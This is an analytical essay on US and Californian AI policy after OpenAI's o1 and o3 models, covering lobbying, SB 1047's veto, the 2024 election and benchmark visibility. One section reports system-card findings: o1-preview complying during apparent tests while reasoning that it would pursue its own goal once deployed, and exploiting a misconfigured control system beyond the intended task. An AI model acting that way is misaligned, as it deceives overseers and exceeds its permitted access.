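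None of these studies measured interest in o1 or o3, so they cannot be used to rank the four models. But people rushed to download DeepSeek's R1 chatbot more than two years after ChatGPT came out, so the public had not stopped responding to news about AI. R1 came with a free app and a fall in the stock market, while o1 had neither, which suggests that people had become selective about which AI news they responded to.

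### A year of models as good as GPT-4

The case that people had become harder to surprise is stronger. In 2024, other companies caught up with GPT-4. Google released Gemini Ultra in February and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March. In July, Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. These models matched or slightly outperformed GPT-4 on various benchmarks, but none improved on it as clearly as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5.

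GPT-4o was faster and cheaper than GPT-4 and could handle speech and images, but its written answers were not dramatically better. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it. Anyone who used ChatGPT without choosing a model therefore got GPT-4o both before o1 came out and after o3 was announced.

Much of the progress in this period was in cheaper and open-weight models, so users of the best models had no reason to notice it. Help Net Security's *AI Index 2025* (2025) reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in 18 months, and that open-weight models came within 2% of closed ones on some benchmarks. Both changes matter to regulators because rules for a few large developers achieve less once many others can run a capable model. But they happened gradually, with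 no single launch to bring them to everyone's attention.

By August 2024, an official could have come to expect less from AI because of the evidence rather than boredom. In spring 2023, people had warned that systems much more powerful than GPT-4 might arrive soon, but 17 months after GPT-4's release the public had seen none. It was reasonable to infer that progress had slowed, though this turned out to be wrong. An official who reasons this way should become more concerned when a model does make a large advance, as o1 did on technical benchmarks. Lower expectations can therefore explain why few officials were looking out for o1, but not why officials failed to react once specialists had pointed out what it could do.

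### Experts lose the advantage of first impressions

Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy at the think tank KIRA, offers an answer in two essays, from December 2024 and early 2025. He supports action on AI risk and was criticising his own side's strategy.

Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that safety advocates succeeded in 2023 because they shaped politicians' first encounters with AI. Politicians knew they understood little about the technology and wanted someone to explain it. Leading researchers could, and they included their warnings in the explanation. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, whose repeated meetings with prominent advocates led to the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute. The American senators who admitted their ignorance at the May 2023 hearing also fit this description.

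In Leicht's view, this approach stopped working for two reasons. Politicians knew more about AI, though less than they thought, so they no longer felt they needed a neutral explanation. An expert who came to see them was now one more lobbyist for a particular policy, and needed allies and political support. The experts had also become known for their positions. An aide could quickly look up which side someone had taken on a controversial bill, and a Republican could dismiss a proposal as something the Biden administration had wanted.

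Leicht's essay for Tech Policy Press adds that early warnings risked a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect. Advocates usually presented a danger as unlikely but serious enough to prepare for, but in short meetings and press reports the caveats were lost and only the frightening scenario remained. His example is the claim that AI could help people create dangerous pathogens. It made the risk tangible, and some decision-makers came away thinking it more urgent than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that existing models added little to the biological threat, the advocates who had relied on the claim most lost credibility. Leicht feared that officials would then disbelieve newer, better-supported warnings.

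However, the warnings were mostly about future models. Biden's reporting rule and Altman's licensing proposal both targeted systems more powerful than GPT-4. Forecasts about later models could still be right even if the chatbots of 2024 were harmless. Leicht accepts much of this. He writes that strong evidence suggests the risks are real, and that his case for waiting is weaker if AI might become dangerous suddenly, without a smaller accident first to serve as a warning.

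The reply defends the warnings as predictions, but Leicht objects to their political effect. Rules for future models impose paperwork and costs now for a benefit nobody can yet see. A politician who backed such rules in 2023 could point to little benefit a year later, and most voters would not have rewarded them for it. Leicht notes that people tell pollsters they support AI safety rules but leave the subject out when listing the issues that matter most to them.

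At least one member of Congress changed his position in the way Leicht describes. Ted Lieu, a Californian Democrat, said in 2023 that AI "freaked" him out and called for regulation. By spring 2024 he was co-chair of the House task force on AI, and he said that being scared of frontier models was not enough for him to legislate. He wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". Altman and Senator Graham had proposed licences for such models about a year earlier, but Lieu's Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, called them "the wrong path" and said that doubts about licensing seemed to be spreading among lawmakers. Lieu's question also supports the threat explanation, because he was asking for a concrete danger and benchmark scores could not show one.

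Leicht writes from experience and offers no measurements, but records of congressional witnesses allow a rough check. Stanford HAI reports that academics made up 25% of witnesses at AI hearings in the Congress of 2023–24 and 15% in the first year of the next one, while industry's share rose from 27% to 37%. This is roughly what one would expect if committees were calling on independent experts less and on companies more. But the coalition explanation also fits these figures, because Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025 and new chairs invite different witnesses. The share of a mixed group that includes non-profit organisations also rose, from 33% to 38%.

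### The growth of AI lobbying

Safety advocates had also faced little organised opposition in early 2023. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counts the organisations that mention AI in mandatory lobbying disclosures. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) gives its totals as 158 for 2022 and 451 for 2023, though later versions of the 2023 figure are slightly higher. *AI Lobby Expands* reports more than 550 in the first half of 2024, and Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) reports 648 for the full year, up 41% from 2023.

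Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted individual lobbyists for Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 17% | 24% | 26% |

The number had been flat from 2020 to 2022 and began to grow during the boom that followed ChatGPT. The count includes lobbying on driverless vehicles and data centres, and it counts a lobbyist who reported working on AI once in a year the same as one who worked on nothing else. Many of the lobbyists worked for hospitals, banks or retailers, which had their own reasons to care about AI rules. In 2025, companies and their trade associations accounted for 82% of the lobbying relationships that Tanglis and O'Grady found.

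Technology companies also increased their lobbying spending, from $68 million in 2023 to $85.6 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). These totals cover lobbying on every subject, from privacy to patents, not just AI.

AI lobbyists worked mostly by explaining the technology to members of Congress and their staff, using slides and briefing papers, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, published before the November 2024 election. Craig Albright, the chief lobbyist of a trade group that includes Microsoft and OpenAI, said they were "pushing on an open door". Most lobbyists wanted to convince Congress that fears about AI were exaggerated and that the United States should not copy the European Union. By 2024, then, industry had taken over much of the role of explaining AI to politicians, a role that Leicht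 considers the source of the safety advocates' early influence. ABC News reports that universities and non-profit groups were struggling to keep up with the companies. Asu Ozdaglar, a department head at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that academics were keeping up but needed access to computing resources to continue doing so.

Safety advocates lobbied as well. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, had a sister organisation whose head of government relations praised the same educational approach. But the opponents of strict rules had more money and a wider coalition. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign that also included Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that strict rules would hand America's lead in AI to China.

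According to ABC News, both lawmakers and lobbyists cited the lack of progress on AI legislation as proof that the lobbying had worked. But lobbyists have an interest in claiming success, and Congress fails to pass most bills even when nobody lobbies against them. The campaign did clearly give members who were inclined to wait a respectable reason to do so.

### The aftermath of OpenAI's board crisis

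The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 made things harder for the advocates. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI risk.

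OpenAI's board never said that a safety problem had led it to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. But many commentators saw the dismissal as a failed coup by people who feared AI, which gave critics a vivid story about what such people might do with power. The crisis also weakened the case for leaving safety to a company's own governance. OpenAI's non-profit board had the unusual power to overrule commercial interests, but when it tried to use that power, employees and investors forced it to reverse the decision within a week. In May 2024 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team they had led, which worked on how to control future AI systems. Leike said publicly that the company had put new products ahead of safety.

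Politicians could have drawn the conclusion that outside regulation was more necessary than before. Some did, particularly in California.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's executive order. Like the order, it was written mainly for the next generation of models.

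Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required developers to have an independent audit every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and it would have barred them from punishing employees who raised concerns.

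Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. This was the main difference from the executive order, which required companies to report their test results but not to act on them. A developer would still have judged for itself, without needing a licence, whether a model was safe enough to release, and would have had to defend that judgment in court if something went wrong.

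Meta, Google, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and many start-up founders opposed the bill, as did well-known academics, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, and Democratic politicians, including Nancy Pelosi. Critics thought the bill too restrictive and, according to Stanford HAI, were especially worried about its effect on open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies or prevent other people from removing the safeguards. Developers feared they would be liable for what those people did, and that the safest course would be to stop publishing weights. Supporters answered that a model capable of causing mass casualties should not be available for anyone to download, whatever the benefits of openness.

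Wiener made several concessions. He limited the shutdown requirement to copies of a model that the developer still controlled. In August he dropped a proposed new state agency and the threat of prosecution for perjury, and narrowed the cases in which the attorney general could seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But according to Tech Policy Press, academics who favoured open models and companies outside the leading group kept up most of their opposition. Leicht expected these opponents to organise faster next time because they now knew one another and which arguments worked.

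The bill's supporters also formed a coalition. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Leicht thought the union's support could hurt the bill as well as help it, because opponents could portray it as an attempt to protect actors' jobs by slowing AI down.

Both houses of the Californian legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, about two weeks before OpenAI released o1, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Its passage counts against the idea that legislators had grown too used to AI to act, since they voted for the most demanding American bill on frontier models so far after 21 months of news about chatbots. The difference from the Senate hearing in May 2023 was the industry's position. Altman had encouraged senators to call for licences, whereas OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which was milder than licensing,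 and most Californian legislators voted for it anyway.

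## September to November 2024: o1, a vetoed bill and the US election

When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, Governor Newsom had until the end of the month to sign or veto SB 1047, and the US presidential election was due on 5 November. This episode is the closest to a direct test of whether a new AI advance could sway an official about to decide on AI rules. It also shows how far the election campaign kept officials from reacting.

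### What o1-preview could do, and for whom

The results in the table come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced the model. AIME is an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, Codeforces runs programming contests, and MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge. Except in the Codeforces row, the figures are for one attempt per question.

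| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview (released in September) | o1 (released in December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, problems solved | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| MMLU | 88% | 92% | 91% |

Only OpenAI and its testers could yet use the model with the most impressive scores. OpenAI also announced that o1 ranked among the top 500 American students on AIME, but o1 made 1,000 attempts at each problem to get that score, and a second program picked the best attempt.

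The gains were uneven even within science. On GPQA's physics questions, o1-preview scored 89% to GPT-4o's 60%, while in biology the two were four points apart. In OpenAI's blind comparisons of the two models, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

At first, only paying ChatGPT subscribers and some software developers had access to o1-preview. Subscribers could send it 30 messages a week, and unlike GPT-4o, it could not search the web or read images and files. A senator's aide who wanted to repeat the experiments of May 2023 would have needed a subscription, and would have learned little about what was new by asking for a speech or a song.

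### The "medium" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Under it, the company rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could release a model only if the rating, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower. In the system card, the safety report that accompanied o1-preview, OpenAI (2024) rated the model medium for persuasion and weapons, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

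Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) reported that medium was the highest risk level OpenAI had ever given a model, but GPT-4o already had that rating for persuasion. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #42* noted that the change with o1 was in the weapons category, where GPT-4o had been rated low.

OpenAI's explanation of the weapons rating gave officials little cause for alarm. Its tests had found that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but the company considered the added risk limited because such experts already knew a great deal. Non-experts would still lack the necessary laboratory skills, which the model could not replace. OpenAI did concede that the result might be "a leading indicator of future developments".

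When OpenAI released the finished o1 in December, it kept the same ratings and published more of the evidence. It had asked 46 biology experts to compare the model's answers to questions about making biological weapons with answers by human experts, and they judged the version without safeguards more accurate in 75% of comparisons. But on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, every model scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. The model was better at written advice than at the practical problems that stop most people from making a weapon, though neither test involved a novice working in a laboratory.

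*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had promised no special precautions at the medium rating, whereas a high rating would have prevented an immediate release. The post also asks what evidence OpenAI had that o1-preview could not help novices with laboratory work, since the company released the model while still developing a test for that.

The card also reported strange behaviour in testing. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave o1-preview a goal and let it find a file showing that its developers wanted something else. In some runs the model followed the developers' wishes during what looked like a test, writing in its reasoning that it would then be deployed and could pursue its own goal. Apollo did not believe the model could cause a catastrophe in this way. In one of OpenAI's hacking exercises, the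 computer o1-preview was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a badly configured control system, used it to launch a new copy of the target and read the answer from the logs. OpenAI called this benign, but wrote that it reflected elements of "power seeking".

Nobody was harmed in these tests, and readers had to get through a long technical document to learn of them. The threat and visibility explanations both predict that this kind of evidence will not prompt governments to act.

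### A warning to the Senate after five days

The Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman in 2023 heard about the rating almost at once, at a hearing on 17 September with four former insiders of AI companies. The subcommittee had almost certainly arranged the hearing before o1's release rather than in response to it, because Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, listed the session and all four witnesses the day after the release.

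William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI in February, told the senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that o1 was the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk. He thought artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. He asked for mandatory testing by outsiders and legal protection for employees who raised concerns.

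Saunders overstated one of o1's results. He said the model had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to winning a gold medal. According to OpenAI's announcement, a version with extra training in programming scored in the 49th percentile under the contest's rules, which allow 50 submissions per problem. It passed the gold threshold only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem.

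Neither Senator Blumenthal nor Senator Hawley mentioned o1 in his opening remarks. Blumenthal warned about Russia, China and Iran using AI to mislead American voters, about faked sexual images of schoolchildren and about voice-cloning scams aimed at the elderly, before he turned to artificial general intelligence (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Both senators already supported a framework that included licences and an independent oversight body, and Blumenthal hoped the hearing would create enough urgency to pass it and several narrower bills.

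This complicates the visibility explanation. The senators most interested in AI did not need to try o1 themselves, because a former employee described it and its biological risk to them under oath. Their framework, already a year old, still did not become law. If visibility was the obstacle, then the other members of Congress, or their voters, had not seen enough.

### Newsom's veto

Yoshua Bengio, who had backed SB 1047, argued publicly that o1 made regulation more urgent. Firstpost reported his call on 16 September, alongside the medium rating and the Californian bill. He then focused on the model's ability to deceive in a statement published in Business Insider's *AI 'godfather' says OpenAI's new model may be able to deceive* (2024) a week before the veto. He wrote that scientists did not know how to make sure that AI would behave as intended, and "that is the reason why regulatory oversight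 is necessary right now".

Bengio tied the argument to the rating more explicitly in a Financial Times opinion article, *AI can learn to think before it speaks*. He pointed out that the risk of o1 helping someone make a biological weapon had risen from low to medium on OpenAI's own scale. Medium was the highest level the company considered acceptable, and he added that OpenAI might have an interest in playing down the concern.

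Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, 17 days after o1-preview came out. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he didn't name o1 or any other model. He wrote that AI capabilities "continue to scale at an impressive pace", but he could have written that before o1 came out.

He gave three main objections. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. It did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. And it was not based on what he called an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

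Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But he contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, which he said dealt with "specific, known risks". He also reminded legislators that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in California.

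The distinction between known and possible risks supports the threat explanation, because a rating that OpenAI itself called limited did not turn a possible danger into a known one. Newsom may also have had an economic motive, since he was proud of California's AI companies and had said publicly that the bill might have a "chilling effect" on the industry. The veto message does not show which mattered more to him.

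Lack of time was not the reason, because Newsom had a finished bill in front of him, was legally required to decide by 30 September, and was not up for election. Most advances in AI arrive when no official has a decision to make, so the timing was unusually lucky for o1's supporters in the debate.

The veto is a weak test of o1's influence, though, for two reasons. Both sides had been lobbying Newsom for months, and few people on either side were still open to persuasion. The bill also probably didn't cover o1. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train the model, but outside researchers generally believe the company built it on a model of GPT-4o's generation, below the bill's threshold. Bengio could argue that o1 showed where AI was heading, but not that SB 1047 would have made OpenAI handle the model differently.

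The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that leaders around the world followed the decision. Newsom asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, to advise on new rules. They delivered their final report in June 2025, nine months after the veto. By then he had more of the evidence he had asked for. A passage quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) states that evidence had grown that AI contributes to weapons risks involving novices.

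### Did reasoning models prove Newsom right about size?

Newsom objected to rules based on how much money and computing power went into training a model. He did not mention reasoning models, but o1 strengthened his objection, perhaps more than he realised.

A threshold for training works if a model's abilities depend mainly on how much computation its developer used to create it. With o1, they also depended on how much computation it used for each answer. OpenAI reported the following results for the same trained model on the same AIME exam:

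| How o1 answered | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each problem | 74% |
| Most common answer from 64 attempts | 83% |
| Best of 1,000 attempts, chosen by a scoring program | 93% |

The improvement between the rows required no further training, so a regulator who knew only the training figure would have missed it. Just after the veto, the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047, said that if o1's pattern held, developers could get round limits on ordinary training by using more computation to produce answers.

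The case against training thresholds is weaker than it looks, because extra attempts help much only when the model is already good. The same 64-attempt method raised GPT-4o's score only from 9% to 13%. OpenAI also found that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning, which also uses training compute. A large training run was therefore still a sign of a capable model, though a small one was less reassuring than before.

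o1 also exposes a problem with Newsom's second objection. He wanted rules to consider where and how people used a model, which makes sense for hiring or medical decisions. OpenAI's concern about o1 was that an expert might get help with a biological weapon from an ordinary chatbot subscription. A rule confined to high-risk settings would miss that, however much computation the model had used.

The obvious fix was to regulate models by their performance in tests, as Biden's order had intended once there was a way to measure their capabilities. SB 1047 would have partly addressed the problem by letting a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027. o1 was therefore a better reason for Newsom to amend the bill than to reject it.

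### Congress had two weeks

The election explanation is most convincing for Congress. Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024), written two weeks after the veto, described Congress as "bogged down in election-year politicking". The organisation wanted state laws and so had a reason to portray Congress as hopeless, but the timing supports its claim, since the election was only weeks away.

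Members of Congress had returned from their summer break on 9 September and had to fund the government before the end of the month. They passed a temporary measure on 25 September, then left to campaign and did not return until 12 November. In the two months after o1-preview's release, Congress therefore sat for less than two weeks and spent much of that time avoiding a shutdown.

The House had already put off its main work on AI. Transformer reported on 13 September that Ted Lieu, co-chair of the House's AI task force, had said its report would be ready by the end of the year and would "inform next year's work". OpenAI had released o1 only the day before, so Lieu is very unlikely to have chosen that schedule in response to it.

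Congress might not have reacted by November even in a quieter year. At the pace that followed GPT-4, a Senate hearing on o1-preview would have come on 14 November, nine days after the election. The 54 days between o1-preview and the election are too few to tell whether Congress was distracted or working at its usual speed.

### Fake voices and crowds in the campaign

Elections can draw attention to an issue rather than away from it. A campaign gives politicians a reason to talk about whatever worries voters, and a candidate can gain by raising a neglected problem. If AI had been such a problem, the election should have increased the reaction to o1.

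Few people treated AI as an election issue. In September 2024, Gallup asked registered voters how important each of 22 issues would be to their vote. AI was not among them, and the economy ranked first, with 52% calling it extremely important. Pew Research Center asked about ten issues around the same time and also left AI out. These polls don't measure how important AI was to voters, but they show that two experienced polling organisations did not expect it to decide many votes.

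Both parties had taken positions on AI policy before OpenAI released o1. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. Democrats supported his approach in their August platform. Neither candidate emphasized the difference. In their only debate, two days before the release, Kamala Harris mentioned winning the race with China on AI and quantum computing in an answer about trade and technology. Donald Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order, but he seldom mentioned it at rallies.

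AI did become a campaign issue in one respect, as a means of deception. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. In August, Trump falsely claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at an airport. In a Pew survey published in September, 57% of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread false information about the candidates.

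Officials acted against deceptive AI content in elections during the busiest weeks of the campaign. Newsom signed three bills against it on 17 September, the day Saunders testified. On 26 September, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million.

These actions suggest that politicians still had some attention for AI. The campaign had focused them on faked voices, pictures and videos, and o1-preview did not produce any of these. OpenAI gave it the same persuasion rating as GPT-4o, and people who compared the two models did not prefer o1-preview for some kinds of writing. A model much better at imitating a candidate might have drawn a very different reaction that autumn.

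### The White House carried on

The executive branch kept working on AI during the campaign. On 24 October, twelve days before the election, Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, a directive to defence, intelligence and related agencies. It made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested, and required the institute to try, within 180 days, to test at least two frontier models before their release. It assigned other agencies to examine AI's use in cyberattacks and in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A companion document barred the agencies from some uses of AI, such as removing human control over a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

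The memorandum was a binding act by the definition used for the events of 2023, because it gave agencies new duties, but companies still took part voluntarily. It covered the subject on which o1's rating had risen, and specialists were telling security officials about the model that month. In *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, a paper for the Aspen Institute, Bengio (2024) described "a new form of AI with internal deliberation" that might be close to human-level reasoning.

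The memorandum was not a response to o1, because Biden had ordered it in his executive order of October 2023. It was due within 270 days and came out about three months late. Its release is evidence that officials could finish a project during a campaign. Starting one is harder because it takes the time of senior people who may be about to leave, and nobody in the White House is known to have started one because of o1.

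The American and British AI safety institutes both tested a version of o1 before its full release in December, according to OpenAI's updated system card. Neither institute existed when GPT-4 came out in 2023. o1 may have led to so little visible policy partly because governments already had institutes to test new models, and a routine test gets less news coverage than the founding of an institute.

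Official activity continued after the election. On 16 November Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Four days later, in San Francisco, the US hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Like the memorandum, the agreement and the meeting had been in preparation for months or longer.

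Britain's Labour government won a large majority in July 2024 and promised that month to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. It had time to introduce a bill that autumn but did not. The EU published a first draft of its code of practice for general-purpose models on 14 November, on a timetable that followed from the AI Act. Both had been quicker to use ChatGPT's release in making policy, so something other than the US election was holding back a response to o1.

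### Too little time, or the wrong winner

"The election" can refer to two causes. One is distraction, meaning that politicians had no time for a new problem before the vote or during the handover. The other is the result, which brought to power people who wanted fewer rules for AI. The election explanation covers only distraction. The Trump administration's policies belong under the coalition explanation, because they could have followed from Trump's victory even if politicians had had plenty of time.

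Before 5 November, the two causes overlap slightly. An official who expected Trump to win had reason not to start a rule that Trump had promised to repeal, even if the official had time to work on it. For example, 180 days from the memorandum's signing ran to April 2025, and a new president could withdraw it before then. To an outsider, holding back because of the likely winner looks the same as being too busy.

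Any distraction from the election should also wear off once the new government has settled in. By then Congress and the White House had a stronger model to consider, o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December, a month before the inauguration.

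## December 2024 and January 2025: o3 and what the public could see

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024, the Friday before Christmas and the last of twelve days of product news. Earlier in the series it had launched the video generator Sora and ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month subscription. Customers could pay for both immediately, but they could not try o3. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) reported that only a limited number of AI safety and cybersecurity researchers would have access at first. OpenAI did not release the full model until 16 April 2025, so for almost four months most people could know o3 only by its test scores.

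### Four tests

| Test | Best earlier score | o3 in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles with unfamiliar rules | 53% | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation |
| FrontierMath, unpublished problems in advanced mathematics | 2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | about 55% | 72% |
| Codeforces, programming contests | 89th percentile of competitors (o1) | rating of 2,727, about 175th in the world |

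François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed ARC-AGI-1 to test whether a program could adapt to a problem unlike any it had seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy, but GPT-4o solved only 5% of the puzzles. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, o1 reached at most 32%, and the earlier record was 53%, set by a researcher who combined a language model with a program that generated and tested many candidate solutions.

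FrontierMath was six weeks old. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had built it with more than 60 mathematicians because models were doing too well on older tests. About a quarter of the problems are at the level of a hard olympiad question, half need graduate-level knowledge and a quarter resemble research. Epoch's Elliot Glazer said o3's score of 25% included problems from every level, not just the easiest quarter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected reactions in *o3, Oh My*, including one from Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu, who had expected a score of 25% about a year later.

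SWE-bench Verified consists of bug reports from open-source software projects, and the model has to change the code so that it passes the project's tests. The best score a year earlier had been 4.4%. On Codeforces, where ratings work much as they do in chess, o3 rated higher than OpenAI's chief scientist. It also scored 88% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 78% for o1, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who took notes during the livestream.

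Chollet's foundation itself checked the ARC-AGI score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) calls the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". Chollet added that o3 was not artificial general intelligence, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score under 30% on a harder version of the test that was nearly ready.

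### Reports that AI had hit a wall

For weeks before the announcement, the press had been reporting that AI progress was slowing. In November Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May, said making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains. The Information and Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Other outlets followed. Frazier and colleagues quote an Axios headline from the same month, "AI's 'bigger is better' faith begins to dim".

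These reports were about the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. o3's gains came from the reinforcement learning that follows, and from using more computation on each answer. The older method could therefore be yielding less improvement even as a newer one yielded a lot. Chollet, who had long doubted that size alone would be enough, wrote that nobody could have obtained o3's results by giving GPT-4 more computing power. Few people who read a headline about a slowdown would have known that it concerned only one way of improving a model.

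Garrison Lovely complained in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* that most big news sites did not mention o3 at all. The day after the announcement, he wrote, readers could still find headlines in The New York Times, WIRED, The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg suggesting that AI was slowing down. He thought the individual stories contained good reporting but were misleading taken together.

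Lovely gave examples rather than a count, and he somewhat overstated the silence. Fortune covered the model within hours, in Goldman's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (2024). The New York Times also reported on o3, according to Human Progress, and The Star in Malaysia published the same text on 26 December as *OpenAI unveils artificial intelligence that can 'reason' through math and science problems* (2024). The timing of the announcement must also have reduced coverage, because newsrooms are thinly staffed at Christmas.

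News coverage of ChatGPT had also started slowly, and began its long climb only five weeks after the launch. By then millions of people had used it and were showing one another the results. People could not do that with o3, so its coverage depended on how interesting editors found its benchmark scores.

### Lovely's argument about invisible progress

*Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025), published on 8 January, gave the fullest statement of the visibility explanation. Lovely argues that people who do no graduate-level science don't notice when chatbots get better at it, but they still see chatbots invent facts or miscount the letters in "strawberry", mistakes that sceptics gleefully share. AI therefore seems to them to have stopped improving.

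He considered the invisible gains more important than the visible ones, because AI companies hoped to automate AI research. His best evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In November 2024, before o3 was announced, METR had given the same machine-learning tasks to AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) and to human experts. The agents did better than the experts when both had two hours. When both had eight hours, the typical expert did better, but the best agents still beat more than a third of the experts.

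The essay originally cited a paper on scientists who had supposedly discovered many more new materials with AI's help. TIME removed the reference after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had studied, disowned the paper in May 2025. The paper had been some of the strongest evidence that AI was already speeding up science outside the computer industry, and officials would have found that kind of evidence easiest to understand.

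Lovely worried that politicians would ignore such progress, but he also reported that many supporters and opponents of regulation believed the US government would impose no safety rules without a galvanising incident. That view fits the threat explanation. If it is right, making o3's abilities more visible would not have been enough to bring about safety rules, because a demonstration can impress people without alarming them.

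### How few people used reasoning models

Access figures support Lovely's account of the public. When o1-preview came out, OpenAI had roughly 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month and about 350 million monthly users, according to reporting by Mike Isaac and Erin Griffith that Willison quotes. The two figures are from slightly different dates, but they imply that about 3% of users had access to o1-preview. The full version of o1, released in December, was also mainly for subscribers.

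Access then widened with little effect on use. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI let free users try o3-mini, a smaller version of o3, but they had to select it. On 10 August 2025, three days after the launch of GPT-5, which switched to longer reasoning automatically, Sam Altman disclosed how many people had done so.

| Share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day | Before GPT-5 | Just after its launch |
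|---|---|---|
| Free users | under 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers ($20 a month) | 7% | 24% |

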